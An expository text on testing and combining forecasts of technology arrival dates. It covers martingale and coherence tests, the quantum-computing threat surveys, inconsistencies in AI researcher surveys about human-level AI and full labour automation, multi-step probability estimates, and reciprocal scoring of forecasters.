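The check supports widening the range but not moving its centre, even if the mean has moved later. Suppose the fusion engineer, whose 80% range was 2034 to 2046, says in 2030 that it is now 2040 to 2052. The spread is the same, but the middle is six years later. The calculation then widens the first range to about 2030 to 2050, still centred on 2040. This is the same range as in the previous section, where the engineer's field had a six-year bias in an unknown direction. Moving the centre later as well would require evidence that the engineer's dates slip regularly, and one slip isn't enough to show that.

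Clements and colleagues explain further tests, devised by the econometricians Patton and Timmermann, that need no outcomes. As an event gets closer, the average squared forecast should increase, since forecasts contain more information. Revisions over a long interval should also be larger on average than those over a shorter interval that ends at the same time. Clements and colleagues adapted the tests to the variances forecasters state, which should shrink as the event approaches. These variances did shrink in surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and the euro area, though the samples for individual forecasters were small and the tests could easily have missed a violation.

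If stated ranges regularly grew as the event approached, that would suggest the early ranges were too narrow. But we couldn't learn from the tests how much to widen them, and "on average" here means over many target years, which we don't have for a single technology.

### Always twenty years away

A forecaster who said in 2000 that human-level AI was twenty years away, and said the same in 2010, was not necessarily wrong the first time. If the technology has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already, the expected wait stays the same until it arrives. Critics who claim that forecasters always put human-level machines 15 to 25 years ahead, as in the joke about fusion power, seem to assume that repeating a forecast shows the first one was wrong.

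If a technology has a constant, continuous hazard rate of 3.47% a year, it has a 3.4% chance of arriving in each calendar year until it arrives, and the median wait is ln 2 / 0.0347 = 20 years. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, the hazard rate is still 3.47%, so the median wait is still 20 years, and a forecaster who understands the technology perfectly will repeat her forecast.

| Years without arrival | Median wait from now | Median date | Chance of arrival by year 20 |
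|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | year 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 years | year 25 | 41% |
| 10 | 20 years | year 30 | 29% |
| 15 | 20 years | year 35 | 16% |
| 19 | 20 years | year 39 | 3% |

She is also calibrated. In a large group of technologies with this hazard rate, half arrive within twenty years of her forecast, whenever she makes it. A quarter still have not arrived after forty years, and an eighth have not after sixty.

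Her probability for year 20 keeps falling, yet it has the martingale property. After one year, there is a 3.4% chance that the technology has arrived, which would make her probability 100%. Otherwise, it falls to 48.2%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 50%. The rule constrains the average revision, so a rare large rise can balance many small falls.

Lewis makes this argument in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, against the view, which he attributes to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that predictable drift is a sign of poor updating. He finds the same lopsidedness in questions without a deadline effect. In early 2022, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Anyone who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour him more often than not. If good news would raise the chance to 63% and bad news would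 lower it to 54%, the average revision is zero when good news is twice as likely as bad. A rational forecast then rises two times out of three. Estimates of quantities, including dates, often behave similarly because they have a hard minimum and a long tail. Lewis gives the example of a start-up's expected value, which usually drifts down and occasionally shoots up.

Lewis allows that some forecasters update too slowly, but argues that identifying them takes a record over many questions. The constant-hazard forecaster shows why one question isn't enough. If ten years pass without the technology arriving, her yearly probabilities have total movement of 0.004 while her uncertainty falls by 0.043, so she seems to move far too little. If the technology arrives in the tenth year instead, her probability jumps from 32% to 100%. Movement then totals 0.47 while her uncertainty falls by 0.25, so she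 seems to move too much. She has done nothing wrong in either case, but one event provides only one of the possible paths.

Forecasts of anything that hasn't arrived yet, including high-level machine intelligence, don't include the jump to 100% that comes with arrival. An analyst who ran Nordhaus's regression on them would see a series of small falls and might mistake it for slow updating. The analyst should instead compare each new probability with the old one after adjusting the old one for the years that passed without an arrival, using the formula from the first section. Suppose an expert said in 2020 that a technology had a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. If 2030 passes without it and there is no other news, the second figure should become 40/90, or 44%. If the expert now says 30%, the adjusted revision is 14 points, not 20. For the constant-hazard forecaster,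 the adjusted revision is always zero. Only repeated adjusted revisions in the same direction are a reason to move a forecast later.

The "always twenty years" complaint is much stronger against someone who gave a narrow range. A constant hazard gives a very wide 80% range, from 3 to 66 years. Suppose instead that a forecaster's 80% range was 14 to 26 years, and that ten years later she still says 14 to 26 years. Her original forecast gave only a 2% chance of arrival in those ten years, so the fact that nothing arrived can't explain a ten-year move. Her first range implies a standard deviation of 4.7 years. Combining that with the ten-year move, using the law of total variance, gives √(4.7² + 10²), or about 11 years. Judging by this path, her first range was less than half as wide as it should have been.

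A forecaster who clearly fails a martingale test over many questions may be misapplying the rules of probability, or may be applying them correctly with the wrong idea of what news to expect. *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi, 2021) shows that the second explanation is possible. In one example, the forecaster starts at 50% and always becomes more confident, ending at 80% a quarter of the time and at 100% otherwise. She could be updating correctly if she thought there was a good chance of discouraging news that never comes. An observer who doesn't know what news she expected can show that she updated incorrectly only if she later gives a chance to something she had called impossible. Her 50% needs raising under either explanation, but a correction estimated from her past revisions works only while the cause persists, and she might learn what news to expect.

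### Seven rounds of quantum forecasts

Surveys of quantum computing provide one of the longer series of forecasts of a single technology. Every year since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have asked specialists how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours. Such a machine would break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Respondents choose one of seven likelihoods, from under 1% to over 99%, for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. Mosca and Piani then average the answers twice, once taking the top of each chosen range and once the bottom. (Both work at evolutionQ, a company that sells protection against quantum attacks.)

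"Within ten years" means a later date in each new survey, so the answers are not yet fixed-event forecasts. Mosca and Piani (2024) write in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* that the upper ten-year estimate rose from 31% in 2023 to about 34% in 2024. But the 2023 estimate is for 2033 and the 2024 estimate is for 2034, so we would expect the second to be higher even if nobody had changed their mind.

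The table compares what each survey implies for 2035. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2023) and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) publish how many people chose each answer. Their 2035 figures come from drawing a straight line between the ten-year and fifteen-year averages. The ten-year range of 28% to 49% in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025) already refers to 2035, so it needs no conversion. The last column shows when the midpoint between the lower and upper averages reaches 50%.

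| Survey | Experts | Chance within 10 years | Chance by 2035 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 17–31% | 23–40% | 2039 |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 23–40% | 2039 |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 28–49% | 2038 |

Correcting for the later end date of the ten-year window in each survey removes the rise between 2023 and 2024. The rise in 2025 remains, but about half of the total increase in the ten-year figure since 2023 came from the window moving forward. Also adjusting for the years that passed without anyone building the machine would change these results very little, because respondents thought it was unlikely to arrive that soon.

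Some of the remaining change may come from changes in who answered. *Predicting 2037*, a commentary on the 2022 round, reports 40 respondents for that round, compared with 26 in 2025. If six people who answered "very unlikely" for the next ten years in 2024 had dropped out and everyone else had repeated their answers, the upper average would have risen from 34% to 41%. Mosca and Piani also track the people who have answered every time, 18 by 2023 and 14 by 2024. Estimates for a given calendar year are steadier in this group than in the full panel, so at least part of the movement in the published averages comes from people joining and leaving.

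The answer scale also adds noise. Its middle option covers 30% to 70%. Mosca and Piani point out that someone whose real estimate is around 30% might choose "unlikely" one year and "about 50%" the next. In the upper average, this person's forecast rises from 30% to 70%. Moving to 70% and back adds 0.32 of movement, more than a rational forecaster who starts at 50% should expect over the whole life of the question.

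With these reservations, the tests can be run on the averages by hand. Nordhaus's test finds no steady drift. Ivezic's (2026) commentary, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, reports that the surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than later ones. The estimates fell in 2022 and 2023, which the survey attributes to the pandemic and tighter funding, and have since recovered. The martingale property allows large revisions after surprising news, and the respondents had good reasons to revise in 2025. One was a new estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, down from the 20 million estimated in 2019.

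Averages of economic forecasts tend to keep moving in the same direction, but that gives little reason to add to the 2025 figure. Lahiri and Zhao found a b of 0.40 to 0.61 for revisions from one month to the next, and a delay of that kind would have mostly ended before the next annual survey.

The movement test has almost no data here. The midpoint for 2035 goes from 32% to 31% to 39%, a movement of only about 0.005, while the pooled test needs at least 3. Uncertainty has risen slightly, because 39% is closer to 50% than 32% is. The total-variance check is clearer, and it doesn't support widening the forecast. The 50% date has moved by less than two years since 2023, which is small compared with the width of the averaged 2024 forecast, whose middle half runs from about 2034 to 2047. But much of that width comes from disagreement between respondents, and some individual ranges may be far too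 narrow.

One respondent in the 2023 survey reported giving roughly the same probabilities every year since 2019, so that the expected date kept moving back, and added, "This is intentional." Someone who saw only the dates would think the forecaster kept getting it wrong. But a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard, meaning the same chance each year that the machine is built if it hasn't been already, would have to give the same answers. We can't check whether that hazard is right from a single machine that nobody has built yet.

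To test individuals properly, we would need each person's answers for fixed years, adjusted for the years that passed without an arrival. The 14 regular respondents could supply these, but they all read about the same breakthroughs and are forecasting the same machine, so their 14 series would provide much less evidence than 14 forecasts of unrelated technologies.

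## Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities agree with each other

Most AI survey respondents answer only once, so they leave no revisions to study. But one questionnaire can contain several questions whose answers depend on each other. An analyst can check whether those answers are coherent, meaning consistent under the rules of probability. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong.

The AI Impacts surveys contain two large inconsistencies. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is roughly twice as long when researchers ask respondents for probabilities instead of years. Respondents also expect the full automation of labour (FAOL) decades after HLMI, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

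### Rules for a set of dates

The probability that HLMI has arrived can't fall as the date gets later, so a bookmaker can take money from the respondent in the first section who gave it a 30% chance by 2035 and 20% by 2045. For 30p, he sells her a bet that pays £1 if HLMI arrives by 2035. For 20p, he buys from her a bet that pays £1 if it arrives by 2045. This puts him 10p ahead. If HLMI arrives by 2035, the two £1 payouts cancel out. If it arrives in the ten years after that, he gains another £1, and if it arrives later, neither bet pays out.

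A milestone also can't arrive before something it includes. If A is impossible without B, then

F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t) for every date t,

so the 50% date for A can't be earlier than the 50% date for B. For example, the first fusion plant to sell electricity can't open before the first fusion plant that generates any.

When a milestone needs several steps, their probabilities multiply, provided that each one assumes the earlier steps have succeeded:

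P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Readers can easily miss this rule when a survey splits a forecast in two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050. It would be wrong to call 2050 the experts' overall 50% date, because 80% × 50% is only 40%. An overall 50% requires 62.5% on the conditional curve, which reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. A straight line between those points gives about 2057. (This treats the median answers as if they came from one person.)

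### Asking for years or for probabilities

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues emailed about 18,500 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues, and 15% responded. They assigned respondents at random to the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years framing and used the same framing for all of a person's questions about dates. Adamczewski lists the answers before any curve-fitting:

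| Question | Median answer, HLMI | Median answer, FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), respondents who were asked to name a year put the 50% point 20 years away. Those who were asked to name a probability gave only 30% for 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. After curve-fitting, the 50% date is 2040 (17 years away) for the first group and 2057 (34 years away) for the second.

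Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted herself. But with random assignment and 1,714 answers to the HLMI question, the two groups should have held nearly the same opinions on average. The effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it occurs for nearer milestones too. Asked when AI could replace retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, 85% of respondents put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

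Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives the published 50% date of 2047. This is a reasonable compromise, but the same respondents could have produced a date seven years earlier or ten years later if the researchers had used only one framing. Anyone who plans around 2047 should treat this range as the minimum error from wording alone, since there may be other ways of asking that nobody has tried.

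Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

### Every task, but not every job

Since an occupation consists of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But respondents to the 2023 survey put the 50% date for FAOL 69 years after the one for HLMI. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and still 56 years in the December 2024 round.

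Averaging can't have created the gap. If every respondent had given FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI for every year, the average probability for FAOL would also have been at least as high. Random differences between the people who answered each question probably don't explain the gap either, because the samples were large (774 people answered on FAOL) and the gap has appeared every time.

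Grace and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a collapse could coherently give FAOL a lower probability. But the disruption would have to be very likely. In the fixed-years framing, respondents on average gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years and FAOL 12.3%. If p is the chance that science avoids disruption for those 20 years, coherence requires roughly

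12.3% ≥ p × 34.7%,

so p can be at most 35%. Respondents would have to expect a major disruption of science within 20 years with a probability of about 65%. It seems unlikely that they meant this, so disruption probably explains only part of the gap.

Respondents may also have interpreted the two questions as being about different events. Some may not have thought of physical work until they read about occupations, or may have taken "full automation" to mean that employers have actually replaced everyone, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Their two answers could then both be sincere and even correct. A coherence check can't distinguish a difference in interpretation from a mistake about AI.

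The order of questions may have mattered too. Before answering on FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs could have corrected a careless first impression that everything will soon be automatable, but it could also have focused respondents on the jobs that are hardest to automate. The most common category of suggestions was computer and mathematical work, the respondents' own field, and people may overestimate how hard their own jobs are to automate.

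### One curve from two answers

Because he sees HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question, Adamczewski combines them. He repeatedly samples from the smaller group of FAOL answers so that both questions count equally, fits a curve that passes exactly through each respondent's three points, and takes the median of all the curves instead of the mean. The table compares the result with the original method, which he re-ran. (For FAOL, the re-run gave 2110 instead of the published 2116.)

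| Forecast | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He combines them partly because of how people use the survey. Of the 20 articles he checked that cite it, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers of those articles would mostly have learnt that researchers expect human-level AI around 2047, but not that their answers to a similar question gave a date in the next century.

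But evidence that respondents' answers depend on wording should make his combined forecast wider. Instead it is narrower, with 55 years between the 20% and 80% dates, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone. The narrowing comes from taking the median, which leaves out most of the disagreement between respondents. Adamczewski shows that disagreement separately. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60%. He has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean, and only moderate confidence in combining the two questions.

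The 2073 date also depends on the equal weights. The better estimate is nearer 2047 if most respondents misread the FAOL question, and nearer 2110 if thinking about particular jobs made people more realistic.

### When a percentage isn't a probability

A coherence check can also go wrong if the numbers aren't probabilities of the event in question. For example, in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute reported these expected shares as the probabilities of the scenarios.

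Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their view, and the descriptions may have made rapid progress seem more normal.

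One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers anything below the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that other questions in the survey allowed very low answers, so if the scenarios had distorted people's views, those answers should not match the 23% and 28%. This is a sensible test, but Bouchard found the questions hard to compare one to one. She also argued that a single version of a question isn't enough to rule out a framing effect, and gave HLMI and FAOL as an example. She is right about this, because the answers AI Impacts received would have looked consistent if it had asked only about HLMI.

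Her other objection was that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), works through an example. An expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

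0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%.

The calculation is the same if 90% and 20% are the shares of panellists she expects to vote for "rapid" in each case, and 36% is then the best answer to the institute's question. But reporting 36% as her probability of rapid progress would overstate that probability by more than half. We can't convert the published 23% back, because some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of an expected vote share. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted that he had misread the question.

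Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel because people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. He also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts both points but notes that two people can answer 50% for different reasons. One thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel to recognise it, while the other thinks the panel will vote at random. Asking for the probability of rapid progress as well as the panel's vote would distinguish them. The institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

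### Moving answers to the nearest coherent set

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2035, 20% by 2045 and 60% by 2060. AI Impacts deletes answers like these. Another option is to change them just enough to make them coherent. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) credits this method, the coherent approximation principle, to a 2006 paper by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi. If we measure change by squared differences, we need the three probabilities x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ that minimise

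(x₁ − 0.3)² + (x₂ − 0.2)² + (x₃ − 0.6)².

The 60% is already higher than the other two, so it can stay. The 30% by 2035 and 20% by 2045 are in the wrong order. Making them equal fixes this, and moving them any further would only add to the change. If x is their shared value, (x − 0.3)² + (x − 0.2)² is smallest when x is their average. The repaired forecast is 25% by 2035, 25% by 2045 and 60% by 2060.

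The repair improves the Brier score, averaged over the three answers, whenever HLMI arrives:

| HLMI arrives | Original score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 0.430 | 0.428 |
| 2036–2045 | 0.297 | 0.262 |
| 2046–2060 | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| After 2060 or never | 0.163 | 0.162 |

This is true in general. Each possible outcome is a coherent set of probabilities, made up of zeros and ones, and any weighted average of outcomes is also coherent. The coherent sets form a solid shape without dents, and the original answers are a point outside it. Moving to the nearest point of such a shape brings us closer to every point in it, including the point for the actual outcome. The total squared error falls by at least the squared distance moved, which here is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

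Unlike most corrections made before the outcome is known, this one is guaranteed to improve the forecast, but the minimum gain, averaged over the three answers, is only 0.0017. Individual answers can still get worse. If HLMI arrives by 2035, lowering the first probability from 30% to 25% makes that answer worse, and the forecast improves only because the second probability rose. The correction also hardly affects the date by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving. Drawing a straight line between the 2045 and 2060 probabilities puts that date at about 2056. If the 30% was right and the 20% was a slip, both should be 30%, and the date is 2055.

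The repair makes a larger difference to HLMI and FAOL. The average probabilities for the next 20 years were 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, but HLMI can't be the more likely of the two. The nearest coherent pair is 23.5% for both, which is the midpoint, much as in Adamczewski's approach. If HLMI includes FAOL and both forecasts are about the same future, the repair must improve their combined score. But 23.5% may still be a poor estimate. If the right probability for both was 35%, the repair improved the FAOL forecast but made the HLMI forecast worse.

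Repairing a panel's incoherent answers before averaging them can give a different result from repairing the average. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) examines the case where experts contradict both themselves and each other. A survey average can be coherent even when some respondents are not. Suppose one expert gives 30% by 2035 and 20% by 2045, and another gives 20% and 40%. Their averages, 25% and 30%, are coherent, so an analyst who averages first will find nothing to repair. If we repair the first expert's answers to 25% and 25% before averaging, the averages are 22.5% and 32.5%.

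Experts also skip questions. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) points out that ordinary averaging needs every expert to answer every question. The coherent approximation principle does not, because the analyst can look for the coherent forecast closest to the answers the experts did give. This would be useful for AI surveys, in which each respondent sees only some of the questions.

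But finding that forecast can take a lot of computing, a problem that Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues address in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers. A timeline is much easier because twenty dates for one milestone give only 21 possible outcomes.

### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

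If a forecaster's probabilities need large changes to agree with each other, she may have thought less carefully or know less about the subject, so an analyst could give her less weight in the average.

Suppose we ask two people for the chance that a technology arrives by 2040 and for the chance that it doesn't. Ana says 60% and 40%. Ben says 30% and 90%, which add up to 120%. The nearest coherent answers take ten points off each, so Ben's forecast becomes 20% and 80%. With equal weights, the average chance of arrival by 2040 is 40%. If we give Ben a quarter of Ana's weight because of his mistake, it is

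(60% + 0.25 × 20%) / 1.25 = 52%.

Weighting can therefore move a panel's forecast much further than repairing the answers alone, in whichever direction the coherent members lean. It also needs no record of past forecasts.

*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) weights forecasts of yes-or-no events by how coherent each forecaster's answers to related questions are. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) combines weighting with adjustments that make the forecasts coherent, for large panels whose members may each forecast different events. According to *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), earlier studies found benefits from making answers coherent and from weighting people by their coherence.

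However, weighting doesn't have the guarantee that the repair has. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) give two reasons why coherent people might be more accurate. Some problems, such as working out what a medical test result implies, can only be solved by following the rules of probability. In other cases, coherence is a clue that someone knows the answer. They found support for both explanations, but weighting sometimes made the combined judgement less accurate, especially when the weights strongly favoured coherent people.

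Neither reason applies very well to AI timelines. The rules of probability are consistent with any date for HLMI, so following them doesn't produce one. A respondent who is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030 is perfectly coherent, as is one who is certain that it never will. Coherence can be a sign of knowledge only if some respondents have the relevant knowledge. It could instead reflect comfort with numbers, and we don't know whether people who are comfortable with numbers tend to forecast HLMI too early or too late.

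Researchers have also tried consistency checks on AI forecasters, since it is easy to ask a model hundreds of related questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that GPT-4 forecast sports records that rose and fell over time, although a record can only improve. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from a model's contradictory probabilities, much like the bookmaker above. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, as measured by Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known.

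This result suggests that consistency could help us choose between forecasters before the outcomes are known. But a more capable model may be better at both forecasting and logic, so making its answers more consistent might not make them much more accurate. A model can also pass many of the checks by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question, regardless of the evidence. And the result may not hold for forecasts of events decades away.

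### Breaking a forecast into steps

A forecaster can also use the multiplication rule to make a forecast. Instead of estimating the probability of AGI directly, they can list the steps that have to happen first, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the results. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, with the limit set at $25 an hour. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

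| Step needed by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.7% |
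| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4% is far below the 10% to 45% range of the panel judging the essay contest they had entered. They are not sceptics about AI in general, as both expect AGI to be much more likely after 2043. Sanders works at OpenAI and has done well in several forecasting competitions. They reject the panel's higher figures because so many things would have to go right in twenty years. Splitting the forecast into steps also shows where the disagreement is. Most of the steps look fairly likely on their own, and the 16% for running costs, which readers can examine separately, lowers the estimate most.

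But a forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic about every step will be much too pessimistic about the whole, because the errors multiply along with the probabilities. If each step were half as likely to fail, so that 60% became 80% and 90% became 95%, the result would be 12%, or thirty times as high.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They identify two ways this could mislead them, one of which is estimating a step without really assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. In a world that already had AGI at $25 an hour, people would have strong reasons to build more chip factories and could use the AGI to design better robots. They say they allowed for this, and that they would otherwise have given lower probabilities for growth in chip production. They also think that progress towards AGI makes war and regulation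 more likely, so the dependence between steps doesn't always favour an early date.

The other problem is that a technology may have several alternative routes. If engineers could find a way for AGI to learn quickly through any of three independent approaches, each with a 40% chance, the probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.6³ = 78%.

Using 40% for the whole step would then be a serious underestimate. A critic can also reverse the calculation, since AGI fails to arrive by 2043 only if every attempt to build it fails. If ten independent attempts each have a 90% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is 0.9¹⁰ = 35%, and AGI arrives with 65% probability. This estimate is no more reliable than the 0.4%, because AI projects share methods and hardware and are far from independent. But it shows that the answer can be high or low depending on which probabilities are multiplied.

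Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose general steps that don't depend on any particular method. "Algorithms for transformative AGI", for instance, covers every kind of algorithm. This is a fair answer for that step, but only if they remembered all the alternatives when they estimated its probability. The argument is harder to make for cheap robots or very fast learning, where an approach nobody has thought of might make the step unnecessary.

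Even without this problem, the multiplication rule can't settle the argument with the contest judges. A judge who gives transformative AGI a 25% chance by 2043 contradicts herself if she also accepts all ten steps and their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders faced a similar conflict, since 0.4% was much lower than their intuition, and they decided to trust the steps. The judge could just as coherently keep her 25% and raise the steps' probabilities to about 87% each on average. To choose between the estimates, she would need evidence about running costs, robots and the other steps, or about which kind of estimate has been more accurate in the past.

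## Scoring forecasters against each other

A survey respondent can be coherent and still know nothing about when human-level AI will arrive. Peer prediction scores each person's forecast against the other forecasts instead of against the outcome. If many people have each seen different evidence, their average is usually closer to the truth than most of their individual forecasts, so a person's distance from the average is a rough measure of her error. Organisers can use peer scores to pay forecasters, and analysts can use them to decide whose forecasts to count. On short-range questions, the scores often identify the better forecasters. But if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, a person who avoids it gets a bad score.

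### Paying people to predict other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that nobody can settle in time to reward the forecasters. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each member's pay depends on how close her forecast is to the other group's median forecast.

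A forecaster who is rewarded for matching other forecasters might guess instead of researching the question. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They might say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They would win if they all said zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same number, then only 500 million can win. The prize also has to be large enough to be worth the effort.

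A more general version of the argument uses a little algebra. Let θ be the true value. Each forecaster sees evidence about θ that is right on average and gets more precise the harder she works. She loses α times the squared distance between her forecast and the truth, because she cares about being right, and π times the squared distance between her forecast and the others' average f̄, because of the prize. Her best forecast is

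f = [α · E(θ) + π · E(f̄)] / (α + π),

a weighted average of what she believes and what she thinks the others will say. If nobody's evidence is biased, she expects the others to be right on average. The two quantities are then the same, and she reports her honest estimate.

The argument for scoring forecasters against each other needs unbiased evidence. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic about pandemics should report something more optimistic than she believes. Karger and colleagues reply that this stops making sense if the others have strong track records. They also consider a forecaster who has found an obscure article that changes her mind. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person who finds it can't change the team's median without persuading many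 teammates, so the method also depends on good discussion within each team.

In Karger and colleagues' first study, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts in early June 2021 about the end of that month. The ten questions covered Covid-19, the weather, oil and share prices, and earthquakes. Everyone gave five points on a probability curve, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. They told the first group that prizes would go to those closest to the actual outcomes, and the second that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. The third group's prizes went to people drawn at random.

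| What the prize depended on | People | Error of the 50% point | Error over all five points | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Chance | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Actual outcomes (the superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The errors are group medians on a scale where the chance group's average is zero and lower is better. For the 50% point, people who tried to match the superforecasters did as well as people who tried to match reality, and both groups did better than the chance group.

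Over all five points, the people scored on outcomes did slightly better than those scored on the panel, and the difference was statistically significant. But this measure adds up the squared distance of every point from the outcome, so it penalises wide ranges even when they reflect the forecaster's real uncertainty. A forecaster would do best on it by giving the same number for all five points. The typical range was wider among people scored on the panel on eight of the ten questions, and the same on the other two. The panel group's worse result may reflect these wider ranges, which may in fact have been better calibrated.

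Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods of this kind and points out that the study didn't test two equal groups predicting each other. Participants probably assumed that superforecasters knew better than they did, which made the truth the obvious target. People predicting forecasters no better than themselves have less reason to aim for it.

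The second study did use two groups that predicted each other. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean the same order). Later research partly supports their combined ranking. It put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and a European study also found that restricting large gatherings had little effect. But the teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later analyses found only weak evidence for such orders.

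In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

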